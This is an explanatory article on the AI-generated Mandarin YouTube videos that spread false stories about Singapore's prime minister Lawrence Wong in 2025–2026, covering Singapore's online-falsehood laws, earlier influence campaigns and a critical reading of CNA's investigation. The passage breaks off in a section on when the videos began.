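# The AI-generated YouTube videos attacking Singapore's prime minister, exposed by CNA in February 2026

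## Singapore's leaders, languages and laws on online falsehoods

On 25 February 2026, the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported that hundreds of AI-generated Chinese-language videos on YouTube were spreading falsehoods about Singapore and its prime minister, Lawrence Wong. CNA analysed nearly 300 of the videos over three weeks and found that more than 30 channels had uploaded them. Seven in ten attacked Wong, with invented accounts of threats to his leadership and infighting among the country's politicians. The South China Morning Post's *Singapore prime minister attacked by hundreds of Chinese-language fake AI videos*, which reproduces CNA's text, says the videos have had millions of views since late 2025 and that bots may be responsible for the views.

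### The handover from Lee to Wong

Singapore is a city-state with 4.2 million citizens and permanent residents. The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed it since before independence from Malaysia in 1965 (DW, 2025), and in that time the country has had only four prime ministers. Lee Kuan Yew held the post for 31 years. Goh Chok Tong followed him in 1990, and Lee Kuan Yew's son, Lee Hsien Loong, took over in 2004.

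Wong, a US-trained economist who entered politics in 2011, took the oath as the fourth prime minister on 15 May 2024. *Wong sworn in as Singapore's fourth prime minister* (Ng, 2024) describes a carefully planned succession meant to ensure continuity. Lee stayed in the government as Senior Minister from the day Wong took over (Prime Minister's Office, *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (May 2024)*, 2024). Lee Kuan Yew and Goh had also stayed in cabinet under that title after stepping down.

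Malay Mail (2026) reported that some of the clips alleged that Lee was about to remove Wong. Viewers who know that Lee governed for twenty years and is still in the cabinet probably find this false story easier to believe than one about a plot by a stranger. But under the constitution, the president appoints and dismisses ministers on the prime minister's advice, so Lee holds his post for as long as Wong wants him there. A prime minister who does not resign can lose office between elections only by losing the confidence of most members of parliament.

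Wong's majority there is large. In the general election of 3 May 2025, his first as leader, the PAP won 87 of 97 seats and 65.6% of the vote, while the main opposition, the Workers' Party, kept its 10 seats, according to International IDEA's *Singapore* (2025). *Singapore GE2025* (Abdul Aziz, 2025) reported that the PAP's vote share had risen by more than four percentage points since 2020. A move against Wong would therefore have to start inside his own party, of which he is secretary-general, and none has come to light. When Wong reshuffled his cabinet in July 2026, five months after CNA's report, The Straits Times' *Changes in Singapore’s Cabinet* (2026) still listed him as prime minister and finance minister, and Lee as Senior Minister.

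### Languages and scripts

Singapore has four official languages: English, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil. Malay is also the national language. English is the working language of government and the main language of schooling, and pupils also study a "mother tongue", which for most ethnic Chinese pupils is Mandarin.

At the 2020 census, 29.9% of residents aged five and over spoke Mandarin most often at home. By 2025 the share had fallen to 26.6%, while the share speaking English had risen from 48.3% to 58.1%, according to *Literacy & Home Language*, a summary of the 2025 household survey by SingStat, the national statistics department. SingStat estimated that about 937,000 people spoke Mandarin most often at home.

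That figure understates how many people could follow a Mandarin video. Among residents who mainly speak English at home, 55.1% speak Mandarin as their second home language. Together, the two groups make up roughly 59% of residents. Far fewer depend on Chinese. Among ethnic Chinese residents who can read, SingStat found that 14.1% read only Chinese, down from 17.3% in 2020, and 69.8% read both English and Chinese. English is the main home language of 81% of Chinese children aged 5 to 14 but only 40.1% of Chinese residents aged 55 and over, so the people least able to check Chinese-language falsehoods against English-language news would mostly be older.

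Singapore's schools and newspapers, like mainland China, use simplified Chinese characters, which have fewer strokes than the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The word for "country", for example, is 国 in simplified characters and 國 in traditional ones. Many readers of one form can work out the other, and software converts between them instantly. The videos that CNA examined had Mandarin narration and subtitles in traditional characters, which are an odd choice for a mainly Singaporean audience.

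### CNA and Lianhe Zaobao

Two news organisations did most of the early reporting on the videos, and both have close ties to the state. CNA, formerly Channel NewsAsia, is an English-language television channel and news site owned by Mediacorp, the national broadcaster. Mediacorp is owned by Temasek, a state investment company whose sole shareholder is the Minister for Finance in his corporate capacity, a post Wong currently holds. Temasek says the government does not direct its business decisions. Mediacorp also receives public money for public-service programmes.

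SPH Media publishes *Lianhe Zaobao*, the country's main Chinese-language daily, and *The Straits Times*. The not-for-profit company took over the newspapers of the listed group Singapore Press Holdings in December 2021, and its first chairman was Khaw Boon Wan, a former cabinet minister. In 2022 the government promised it up to S$180 million a year for five years. Newspapers need a government permit to publish, and broadcasters need a licence. Both outlets cover the opposition and carry some criticism of policy, but the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders has for years ranked Singapore in the lower half of its world index.

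*Zaobao* reported the story first. Fawzi (2026), in *Speech by Fadli Fawzi On AI and Media Literacy*, cited its 5 February article on a surge of sensational videos claiming that rivals were forcing Wong out. CNA's report came almost three weeks later. CNA (2026) says its CNA Verify unit investigates disinformation operations, "particularly those targeting Singapore".

State-backed media were reporting on attacks against the head of the government that helps fund them, which is a reason to read their judgements on motive and threat with some care. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the videos existed or that their stories were false, because the clips were on a public platform and people with no interest in flattering Wong accepted the basic facts. One of them was Fawzi, a Workers' Party member of parliament. *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong*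 (2026), published by The Online Citizen, a site that has often clashed with the government, also called the videos false.

### Terms for false content and covert campaigns

Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive. One case that CNA (2026) described in November was a claim about a secret meeting with Singapore's ambassador to Indonesia that never took place. Misinformation is any false content, whatever the intent. During the pandemic in 2020, a false message claimed that supermarkets would open only two days a week. People who forwarded it in good faith were spreading misinformation.

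A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered video, image or recording that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. SUTD's *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister’s Secretary using deepfake technology* (2026) summarises a Chinese-language newspaper's report of a fraud in which criminals staged a video meeting with fake political leaders and persuaded a businessman to transfer more than S$4.9 million. A synthetic voice-over is narration that software produces from a script. If an anonymous computer voice tells an invented story about Wong over ordinary news pictures, the video is disinformation but contains no deepfake.

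Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means that accounts work together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. An example would be ten pages that pose as unrelated news channels but belong to one operator. The term applies whether or not the posts are true, and wherever the operator lives.

"Hostile information campaign" is the Singapore government's term for organised online activity by outsiders meant to harm the country's interests. SG101's *Hostile Information Campaigns and Foreign Interference*, a page on a government education site, gives an example from a 2021 speech by the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam. During a dispute with another country in 2016 and 2017, social media accounts that had been inactive for years began to post commentaries and videos that undermined Singapore's foreign policy position. Many were in Mandarin and aimed at Chinese-speaking Singaporeans,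 and they spread widely through chat applications. The page relies on the minister's account and does not name the country or give evidence of who ran the accounts.

### The three laws

Three Singapore laws let the authorities act against online content without going to court first: the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA), the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act 2021 (FICA) and the Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 (OCHA).

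| Law | Who decides | Who may receive an order | Test | What an order can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POFMA | Any minister | The person who posted the statement; online platforms; internet access providers | A false statement of fact has reached the public in Singapore, and the minister considers an order to be in the public interest | Attach a correction, remove the statement or block access to it |
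| FICA | The Minister for Home Affairs | Account holders; platforms; internet access providers; app stores | The minister suspects, or has reason to believe, that someone is acting online for a foreign principal, and considers an order to be in the public interest | Block posts or accounts, or compel disclosure of information |
| OCHA | Officers whom the government designates | Account holders; platforms; internet access providers; app stores | An officer reasonably suspects that online activity furthers a listed crime | Remove or disable content, restrict accounts, or block sites and apps |

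POFMA covers the widest range of subjects of the three. A statement counts as false if it is false or misleading in whole or in part. The public interest includes national security, relations with other countries, elections and public confidence in the government. The Act does not cover opinion or satire unless a reasonable person would take it for a statement of fact. A minister decides on an order, and an office within the media regulator issues it. The usual order is a correction direction, which requires the recipient to display a notice that the statement is false and where to find the facts. The original post stays up. The recipient can be given a direction even without having known that the statement was false. If the author is anonymous or abroad, the minister can order the platform to show the notice to its users in Singapore instead.

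Someone who objects must first ask the minister to change or cancel the order and can then appeal to the High Court. The court can set a correction direction aside on three grounds: the statement did not reach the public in Singapore, it was true or was not a statement of fact, or compliance is technically impossible. The court cannot set a direction aside because it did not serve the public interest. The long argument over the law centres on this limit, since ministers can use the law against statements about their own conduct. The Online Citizen reported 89 cases since 2019, mostly concerning politicians, independent media and activists. MDDI (2026), the digital development ministry, told parliament that it had issued no correction directions over the AI-generated videos about Wong.

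FICA can apply even to accurate posts if the minister has grounds to suspect that a foreign principal is behind them. Foreign principals include foreign governments, political parties, companies and individuals, so the minister does not have to show that a state is responsible. The minister can have material blocked and demand information from platforms to help establish who is running an operation. Appeals go to a tribunal headed by a Supreme Court judge, and the ordinary courts can only check whether the authorities followed the correct procedure. FICA also requires local proxies, such as politicians or organisations that take foreign money, to disclose certain donations and affiliations.

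OCHA requires suspicion of a listed crime, such as terrorism, drug trafficking, incitement to violence or stirring up hostility between racial or religious groups. The threshold is lower for scams and malicious cyber activity, where an officer can act on suspicion that an account or site is being used to prepare for the offence. An invented story about a cabinet quarrel could meet POFMA's test even if its author were unknown, and FICA's if the minister suspected foreign involvement, but an officer using OCHA would first have to link the story to a listed crime.

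## AI-made political videos before the campaign, 2023 to 2025

By the time the YouTube videos about Wong appeared in late 2025, the government had used FICA against a set of videos about his rise to office, and parliament had passed a separate law against deepfakes of election candidates. Australian researchers had also described a network of about 30 YouTube channels with synthetic voice-overs.

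### Shadow Play

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, described a network of at least 30 YouTube channels in its 2023 report *Shadow Play*. The channels had published more than 4,500 videos since about mid-2022. They had 730,000 subscribers and just under 120 million views, or roughly 27,000 per video.

Most of the material consisted of video essays, a popular YouTube format in which a narrator argues a case over pictures and clips. Software produced the narration, and some videos had AI-made presenters. ASPI believed this was one of the first influence operations to combine video essays with AI voices. The videos were in English and promoted claims that China was beating the United States in technology and in the competition for rare earths, that American alliances were breaking up and that the dollar was weak.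 Several channels claimed that China had made a 1-nanometre chip without a lithography machine, the equipment that prints circuits onto silicon. Singapore's politics were not among the six main themes ASPI listed.

ASPI's researchers came across the network through a video about Iran's possible use of BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. An X user, probably a real person, shared the video from a channel called Deepin Moments in late October 2023, and the post drew more than 200,000 views. ASPI searched three years of online material and found no earlier version of the story, according to Cyber Daily's *Massive Chinese disinformation campaign uncovered on YouTube* (2023). The researchers then opened a new YouTube account and steered its recommendations with videos from the channels they already knew, which led them to more channels of the same kind.

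They linked the channels by comparing the videos and their metadata. Four channels covered a sale of Chinese buses to Nicaragua, and all four videos showed the same English-language news page after thirty seconds. Other channels shared a title sequence or a computer-generated image of a bombed building. Many posted at similar times with similar thumbnails and the same search keywords, and several used the names of other channels in the network as keywords. One channel, Asian Quicktake, had introduced itself in earlier videos as Vision of China, the name of another channel.

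Content farms copy each other's footage and keywords, so unconnected operators could produce some of these similarities. Copying doesn't as easily explain why a channel was introduced by a different channel's name. Together, the signs suggest that the channels probably shared an operator, or at least a supplier.

ASPI was less certain about who the operator was. It thought the operator probably spoke Mandarin, because the English often read like a direct translation of Chinese phrases and many topics had first appeared in articles published in mainland China. The network's behaviour did not closely match that of any state actor known for such operations. In its own summary, ASPI wrote that the operator "could be" a commercial actor with some state direction, funding or encouragement. Cyber Daily, reporting on the full study, said more strongly that ASPI thought state direction or support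 likely. The evidence fits the weaker wording better, because videos can suit Beijing's foreign policy without Beijing having paid for them, and one of the channels had taken money from American and Canadian companies to support its production.

ASPI sent its findings to YouTube on 7 December 2023. By the next day YouTube had removed 19 channels, ten for coordinated inauthentic behaviour and nine for spam. A week later Synthesia, a British company whose AI presenters the network had used, disabled the account behind one of the channels. ASPI saw signs of a genuine audience in the comments but could not tell how many of the views and subscribers were real. It suspected that the network had more than 30 channels, because it had seen some in Indonesian that it left out of the study.

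New Geopolitics' *The Infinite Slop Machine* (2026) argues that Shadow Play should have led YouTube to anticipate later networks that used the same techniques. It also argues that removing accounts is not enough, because AI lets an operator replace a channel almost immediately, and that YouTube should look for videos with the same meaning and for coordinated posting. The first argument is hard to dispute, because two years before CNA's report YouTube had a detailed description of such a network and had confirmed part of it with its own removals.

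### Deepfakes of Lee and Wong

The first widely reported deepfakes of Singapore's leaders advertised investment scams. On 29 December 2023 Lee, then still prime minister, warned the public about a video in which he appeared to promote an investment (Chia, 2023, *Public urged to be on guard*). Someone had altered a real interview he gave in March 2023 to CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, so that he and the presenter discussed an investment platform supposedly designed by Elon Musk and approved by the Singapore government. The presenter urged viewers to click on a link and register. Similar videos impersonated Wong, then deputy prime minister, according to RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies. Lee warned the public about another investment video in early June 2024 (The Star, 2024, *Ex-Singapore PM Lee warns that video of him promoting investment scam*).

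Later that month, two TikTok videos appeared to show Lee, by then Senior Minister, talking about US-China relations, tensions in the South China Sea and the two powers' dealings with the Philippines. One used footage of what looked like his 2022 National Day Rally speech, and the other used a clip from his last media interview as prime minister. When Lee warned about them on 27 June, one had more than 146,000 views and the other more than 190,000, according to a news article reproduced in AI Incident Database's *SM Lee warns of 'malicious' deepfake videos of him* (2024). TikTok removed both. Its rules prohibit AI-made content that falsely shows a public figure taking a position on a political issue.

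The investment videos exploited Singaporeans' trust in their leaders to get money from viewers. Lee said that the TikTok videos might not have a commercial motive, but that someone wanted viewers to believe the opinions in them were his or the government's. He called this potentially harmful to the national interest, but did not say who had made the videos. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 988* records the two videos separately from the frauds because they seemed intended as disinformation. A false statement on the South China Sea in a Singaporean leader's voice could cause trouble with several governments, whoever made it, but two videos are too few to show a campaign.

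### The order against Guo Wengui's network

A coordinated effort aimed at Wong had begun two months earlier. On 15 April 2024 the Prime Minister's Office announced that he would take over from Lee a month later. Between 17 April and 10 May, 92 accounts on X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok published more than 120 posts with videos about the handover. The posts alleged that a foreign actor controlled Singapore and had been behind the selection of its new generation of leaders, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Account Restriction Directions Under the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act 2021* (2024).

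The ministry did not name the foreign actor, but Ng and Devaraj (2024) identified it as China in *S’pore orders social media sites to block 95 accounts*. They had seen the posts, one of which placed Singapore in the "back pocket" of the Chinese Communist Party. The accompanying videos showed Guo Wengui speaking in Mandarin, and a few had automated English voice-overs. Other posts alleged that the Chinese government hid money in Singapore.

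Guo is a former property developer who fled China for the United States in 2014 and built a following there as a critic of the Communist Party. The ministry linked the 92 accounts to him and to two organisations he had founded with Steve Bannon, a former chief strategist to Donald Trump. Three more accounts belonged to a Singapore chapter of one of these organisations.

On 19 July 2024, the ministry ordered the five platforms to block all 95 accounts for users in Singapore. It was the first time that the government had used FICA to block social media accounts. In the same week, an American jury convicted Guo of defrauding his online followers of more than US$1 billion. The ministry believed that the network could use the accounts for hostile information campaigns against Singapore. It cited the coordinated posting, other stories about Singapore that the network had spread, and the timing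 of the posts, which it took as a sign of planning.

Little public evidence links the accounts to Guo. The ministry published a list of them but did not explain how its investigators had connected them to him. Videos of Guo speaking make a connection plausible, but admirers could have reposted them without his direction.

In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Details Regarding Posts* (2024), the minister of state Sun Xueling told parliament that the posts had low reach in Singapore. The ministry had found no evidence that anyone based in Singapore ran the accounts, and had detected no further posts of this kind after 10 May, ten weeks before the order. So the government was willing to use FICA against videos that had a small local audience and had already stopped. The ministry's *FICA HIC Directions Issued*, last updated on 30 January 2026, eighteen months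 after the order, lists no other order.

### The election deepfake law and the 2025 vote

In October 2024 parliament unanimously passed the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill, which bans certain deepfakes of candidates during an election. The law took effect on 22 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill (No 29/2024) entered into force*, but the ban applies only once an election has been called.

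Teo (2024), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, set out four conditions that a video, image or recording must meet:

- It is, or includes, online election advertising, meaning material that people can reasonably regard as intended to help or harm a party or candidate at the polls.
- Someone has generated or manipulated it digitally, with AI or with older editing tools.
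- It depicts a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do.
- It is realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe it.

Flattering deepfakes are as unlawful as hostile ones, even if they are labelled as AI-made. Cartoons and obvious jokes are allowed. The Returning Officer, the official in charge of the election, can order the person who posted the material to take it down, or order a platform to block it in Singapore. A platform that disobeys can be fined up to S$1 million. Normally the candidate must first declare that the depiction is false, and a candidate who knowingly lies about this can lose their seat. A ministry spokesperson told Mothership (2024) that POFMA works when the government knows the facts, for example about housing prices, but that often only the candidates know what they said.

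The new law was first tested at the general election of 3 May 2025. CNA found 73 AI-made election videos posted on TikTok between 15 April, when the election was called, and 19 April, according to The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025). It had found 64 in the preceding month, so the daily rate had risen about sevenfold. CNA judged that 11 of the 73 might break the law because they contained generated or manipulated images of prospective candidates. Wong appeared in seven of the 11. The count rises to 27 if it includes videos that combined real footage of prospective candidates with AI presenters or synthetic voice-overs.

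A news organisation made these assessments, and the Returning Officer might have reached different ones. Some of the videos showed politicians in football kit, imperial robes or a Wonder Woman costume, which few viewers would take for real. The most widely circulated of the potentially problematic videos showed an AI-made portrait of Wong with a synthetic voice-over in Thai, and had more than 70,000 plays. Its caption, that Singapore had dissolved parliament ahead of a general election, was true.

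Other material was plainly hostile. The South China Morning Post reported that before the election was called, former president Halimah Yacob went to the police over a deepfake that showed her criticising the government. During the campaign, news organisations found at least 20 fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram that posted misleading content about political parties, many of them with AI-made pictures of supposed Singaporeans, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Fake social media accounts target political parties ahead of GE2025* (2025). Teo said afterwards that Singapore had largely avoided a spike in malicious deepfakes or large-scale coordinated misinformation, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Laws alone not enough to combat deepfakes and misinformation, says minister*.

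### Why the election law did not cover the YouTube videos

The ban starts when the president issues the writ that calls an election and ends when polling closes. In 2025 it ran from 15 April to 3 May. No election was under way when the videos about Wong spread on YouTube months later, so the Returning Officer could not act against them.

Some members of parliament had wanted a longer ban. In *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, Teo (2024) replied that a ban could not begin a fixed number of days before an election, because nobody knows the polling date until the writ is issued. The law also protects only people who are standing, so it protects no one outside an election. Between the writ and nomination day, it covers those who have paid their deposit and agreed to let the Elections Department publish their names.

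Even during an election, the law would not have covered many videos of the kind that CNA described in 2026, because an anonymous narrator who invents a plot against Wong does not depict him saying or doing anything. Teo had considered this sort of case in 2024, when another member asked about an AI-generated podcast that discussed a candidate's past. She answered that people tend to treat such talk with some scepticism, as they do coffee-shop gossip, whereas a realistic deepfake persuades them that they have seen the event for themselves. Her reasoning is less obviously right when a newsreader's voice delivers the gossip on dozens of channels at once.

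Outside election periods, Teo pointed to POFMA, OCHA and the law on harassment, and promised a code of practice that would require large platforms to counter deepfakes all year round. The government intended to issue it in 2025. In March 2026 the POFMA Office's *Codes of Practice* page still listed three codes, none of them about deepfakes. When a member of parliament asked about compulsory labels for AI-made content in August 2026, MDDI (2026) cited its general online safety codes and said it would assess whether to require watermarks or similar technical standards.

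### What was new by late 2025

Earlier campaigns had used most of the same techniques. Shadow Play had run a comparable number of YouTube channels with synthetic voice-overs. It had 4,500 videos, compared with the nearly 300 that CNA analysed, which were only a sample. Guo's network had already used Mandarin videos to cast doubt on how Wong came to power. AI-made news channels had also invented stories about the domestic politics of a single country, Canada. In *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025), DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation, counted 23 videos that cast doubt on the electoral process, mainly in two constituencies. Some alleged an unexplained surge of advance votes for the Liberal Party in one of those constituencies, although the election authority did not publish advance votes by party. DFRLab thought the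 AI software might have made up some of these claims, in which case nobody had set out to write them.

No case on record before late 2025 had targeted Singapore with this combination of dozens of YouTube channels, synthetic Mandarin narration and a steady supply of invented stories about the prime minister's fall. Guo's accounts posted about the handover for less than four weeks, and the TikTok videos of 2025 clustered around the start of an election campaign, but the YouTube videos continued into February 2026 without a handover or an election to prompt them. The makers of the 2024 deepfakes had used Lee's face and voice to lend authority to a false message about foreign policy, while some of the new videos portrayed him as about to remove his successor.

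Earlier Chinese-language channels of this kind may have gone unnoticed. ASPI studied only English-language channels, and CNA's election count found videos only on TikTok.

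## What Zaobao and CNA found, late 2025 to February 2026

On 17 January 2026 a YouTube video claimed that "Singapore's Lawrence Wong's resignation is a foregone conclusion", in the words of a parliamentary question by Fawzi, the Workers' Party member. MDDI answered that he was probably referring to a group of accounts that had recently published many AI-generated videos with made-up stories. It did not say who had uploaded this video or how many people had watched it. The Online Citizen wrote that several videos had made the claim since 17 January.

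### Zaobao's report of 5 February

*Lianhe Zaobao* wrote about these videos nineteen days later, under a headline about the invention of a 变天 in Singapore politics. The word literally means a change in the weather but commonly refers to a change of regime. The article cited Fawzi as saying that AI could produce a 20-minute video of this kind within minutes, for as little as one or two US dollars. A ministry spokesperson told the newspaper that the ministry had observed multiple accounts publishing fabricated claims about domestic politics. The government therefore knew of the videos almost three weeks before CNA's report.

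The newspaper also interviewed Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, whose comments appear in NUS Computing's *Fabricating Political Upheaval in Singapore*. Tung said that recent political developments had made people, particularly those with anti-establishment leanings, more likely to watch such videos. He warned that some videos might be a cover for fraud, using invented news to promote a product or service. He thought such material would remain difficult to regulate and suggested filtering it with AI, much as email services filter spam.

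In Zaobao's article, neither Fawzi nor the university gives a count of videos or channels. The figures repeated in later reports all come from CNA.

### How CNA counted

CNA analysed nearly 300 videos from more than 30 channels, an average of fewer than ten per channel. The South China Morning Post's text says it analysed them "over three weeks", which more naturally means the time the work took. In that case, CNA started in early February, around the time of Zaobao's article, and may have been following it up. The phrase could also mean the period in which the videos appeared. That would be about 14 videos a day, compared with about three a day if they had appeared over three months.

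The summaries of the investigation by Malay Mail, The Online Citizen and Marketing-Interactive (*'Adequate' public media funding urged as AI disinformation rises*, 2026) don't explain how CNA chose the videos, how it decided that a video was AI-generated, or what it counted as an attack on Wong.

The best-known figure from CNA's analysis is that seven in ten of the nearly 300 videos it examined, or about 200, attacked Wong. The same channels also carried videos about other world leaders, which CNA did not include in the 300, so the figure is not Wong's share of everything the channels posted. It also counts videos rather than views, so the videos about Wong may have drawn more or less than 70% of the audience.

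The share also depends on how CNA searched. A YouTube search for Wong's name will return mostly videos about him, while a search for "Singapore economy" will return more about ports and companies. Duplicates could also shift the share, because CNA found channels that had posted identical scripts. If ten channels post the same script about Wong, it counts as ten attacks, so the sample could contain well under 300 different stories.

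### Why the sample does not give the campaign's size

CNA probably found the videos by searching YouTube and looking through the channels that turned up. That method gives a minimum count of the videos but can't show how many it missed. YouTube ranks search results instead of listing every match, and it favours videos it expects the user to watch, so a clip with very few views may never appear. Videos that YouTube or their owners have already deleted won't appear either. CNA reported that some clips and channels had disappeared during this period while new ones quickly took their place, which it said made the true scale hard to determine.

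Researchers can sometimes estimate a hidden total by searching twice, independently, and comparing the results. If the first search finds *a* videos, the second finds *b*, and *m* videos turn up in both, the total is roughly *a* × *b* ÷ *m*. If one search finds 300 videos and another finds 200, an overlap of 100 would suggest a total of about 600, while an overlap of 20 would suggest about 3,000. The formula assumes that every video is equally easy to find and that none is added or removed between the searches. Neither assumption holds well on YouTube, so even a second search would have given CNA only a rough figure.

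CNA's count also leaves out other platforms. Benjamin Ang, who heads a national security research centre at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), wrote about the same wave of videos the day after CNA's report. In RSIS's *The Trouble When Fact-Checking is In English and Social Media Isn't* (2026), he says channels on YouTube and TikTok had produced hundreds of videos in the previous few months.

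So there were probably many more than 300 such videos. A single campaign may not have produced more than 300, though, because some of the channels in CNA's sample may have been unrelated to the others.

CNA called the videos one of the largest and most persistent public campaigns against Singapore in recent years. Guo Wengui's campaign was smaller and shorter, which supports this claim. But published counts exist for few earlier campaigns, and CNA has some interest in the threat looking serious. The day before its report, Henry Kwek, a governing-party member of parliament, had called for adequate and sustainable funding of public media as a defence against AI-generated disinformation, naming CNA and *Zaobao* among the outlets. Nothing suggests that CNA timed its report to help him.

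### What the videos looked and sounded like

The videos in CNA's sample had synthetic Mandarin voice-overs and subtitles in traditional Chinese characters. Their makers added many hashtags naming Singapore or Wong, a form of search poisoning.

Ang's team looked at channels of this kind and found a "motley collection". Some ran stock video or old television footage under a rapid voice-over with captions, and others showed a single influencer talking to the camera. But channels that looked quite different often used the same script word for word. Ang mentions two titles, "Singapore is starting to bleed" and "The chaos in Singapore", which are alarming but too vague to disprove.

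His description also shows that "AI-generated" covers several kinds of video. Fawzi told parliament that the videos were entirely generated using AI, but that cannot be true of a video built from old television footage, even if software wrote the script, read it aloud and edited the pictures. Ang does not say whether the influencers he describes were AI-made presenters or real people reading a script somebody had sent them.

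Some of the videos in CNA's investigation showed a deepfake of Charlie Munger, the American investor and business partner of Warren Buffett, Marketing-Interactive reported. Munger died in November 2023, about six months before Wong became prime minister, so he cannot have commented on Wong's time in office. He had often praised Lee Kuan Yew, which may be why someone thought him a credible voice on Singapore. OECD's *AI-Generated Disinformation Campaign Targets Singapore's Prime Minister* (2026), a software-written entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions "deepfake avatars" without identifying them, and may be referring to these clips.

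None of the summaries of CNA's work describes a deepfake of Wong. Most of the videos seem to have had a narrator talking about him.

### The evidence of coordination

CNA found signs of coordination among at least 10 of the channels, according to Marketing-Interactive. These were accounts created within minutes of each other, and videos uploaded at the same time with identical scripts and pictures.

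Identical scripts alone would be weak evidence, since operators could have copied them, as in Shadow Play, or bought them from the same supplier. Simultaneous uploads are harder to explain by copying, because nobody can copy a video before it is published. A shared supplier could still explain them if it sent the finished video to all its customers at once.

The creation times are stronger evidence of a single operator. A copycat can choose to post at the same time as another channel, but has no reason to create its own channel within minutes of a stranger's. YouTube's channel pages show only the date an account joined, but software that queries YouTube's public data can obtain the exact time. With millions of channels, two unrelated ones will often share a creation time by chance, but it is much less likely that several would share one and then publish the same scripts about Singapore at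 the same moment.

Given these signs, one person or group probably ran the channels, or at least set them up. If so, this was coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The evidence is better than much of what ASPI had for Shadow Play.

But it applies to only about a third of the channels. For the other 20 or more, the summaries mention only shared features such as the voice-overs, subtitles and hashtags, which any content farm could copy after seeing that they drew viewers. Ang found that scripts recurred word for word across very different channels, which is equally consistent with a single operation or a trade in scripts.

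### The stories about Wong's fall

Most of the stories about Wong came in one of two forms: he was about to lose office, or he had already lost it.

In the first group, Lee Hsien Loong was said to be plotting to dismiss and replace his successor, Lawrence Wong. No document can disprove a secret plot, but Wong was not replaced. He was still prime minister when MDDI answered Fawzi on 5 March, and in June 2026 Singapore Law Watch carried remarks he had made as prime minister, including on whether a cabinet reshuffle was coming. In July he kept Lee in the cabinet, which he would have been unlikely to do if Lee had just tried to overthrow him.

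The claim of 17 January belongs here as well. A "foregone conclusion" is a prediction, and this one failed.

Other titles included the claim that Wong had "fallen from power". Anyone could have checked within seconds that this was false when it appeared.

The title "shortest-serving PM" was literally true when CNA published its report. Wong had been in office for 21 months, less time than any of his three predecessors had served, but the same is true of almost any new prime minister. The title is false only if viewers take it to mean that his time in office was over, as many probably would when it appeared beside titles about his fall from power. If a viewer or a platform complains, the maker of such a title can defend it as literally true.

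The succession from Lee to Wong was less smooth than the final handover suggested. Fortune (2023) reported that Lee had hoped to step down before he turned 70. He was delayed by the pandemic and by the surprise withdrawal of Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister and his expected successor. Wong was therefore the second successor the party had chosen. Viewers who remembered Heng's withdrawal may have found it easier to believe that a second leadership plan had collapsed, though the withdrawal is not evidence of a quarrel between Lee and Wong.

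The Online Citizen quoted MDDI as calling the claims "wholly fabricated and outlandish". The public record independently confirms this for the stories about Wong's fall.

### Hainan's port and the departing companies

About 90 videos in the sample did not attack Wong specifically. Many of the stories about the economy and foreign policy presumably appeared in these videos, although one video could combine several themes.

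One story was that a rival port in Hainan would take Singapore's trade and cause its economy to collapse. Hainan is a Chinese island province that Beijing is turning into a free-trade zone. On 18 December 2025, at about the time the videos were spreading, it began to operate as a separate customs area, where most foreign goods can enter tariff-free. The videos thus started from a real event.

CNA answered the claim with port statistics. In 2025, Singapore handled the equivalent of a record 44.66 million 20-foot containers, up from 41.12 million in 2024. It remained the world's second-busiest container port after Shanghai.

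The figure disproves any claim that the port was already in decline. It is weaker evidence about the future, because Hainan's new customs rules applied for only the last two weeks of 2025. Geography is a better reason to doubt the story. Most containers that arrive in Singapore leave on another ship, because the port lies beside the Strait of Malacca, the main sea route between East Asia and Europe. Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres to the north-east, and lower tariffs there will not change Singapore's advantage in location. Hainan may well win some of Singapore's business in processing or trading goods, but that loss would be far smaller than a collapse.

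Other videos alleged a "mass exodus" of Fortune 500 companies, the largest American companies by revenue. The Online Citizen wrote that official data directly contradicted this claim, citing the container figures. Those figures do not contradict it, because ships would keep transferring cargo in Singapore even if several American companies moved their regional offices to another city.

The claim that Fortune 500 companies left Singapore in large numbers is very probably false. These companies are public or otherwise prominent, and if many had left, thousands of jobs would have been lost and media around the world would have reported it. A proper test would require a list of those with offices in Singapore before and after the supposed exodus, which none of the reports on the videos provides. MDDI rejected the storylines as entirely made up but gave no figures on companies in its answer to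 Fawzi. Individual companies do sometimes cut or move staff, and a scriptwriter could have exaggerated one such decision into an exodus.

### A pawn of America that betrayed America

The videos contradicted each other on foreign policy. Malay Mail reported that some called Singapore an American pawn, while others invented ways it had betrayed the United States. YouTube might recommend the two stories to different viewers, but a government with a message to spread would normally choose one, so the contradiction may be evidence that a government did not make the videos.

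The facts fit the word "pawn" badly, although it is a judgement and cannot be checked as a container count can. Singapore has let American warships and military aircraft use its bases under an agreement first signed in 1990, but it is not a treaty ally of the United States, and China is its largest partner in goods trade. In the remarks that Singapore Law Watch carried, Wong said that a stable relationship served both powers and that Asia did not want a world of competing spheres of influence. This position is hard to describe as obedience to Washington, though a critic could call it fence-sitting.

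A claim of betrayal, unlike a judgement, implies that something specific happened. Malay Mail does not say what Singapore was supposed to have done, so an outsider cannot check each version of the claim. Access to the bases has continued, which is evidence against any claim of a complete break.

### When the videos began

CNA wrote in February 2026 that the videos had surfaced "late last year", meaning late 2025. The Online Citizen wrote on 5 March that they had first appeared in late 2024.

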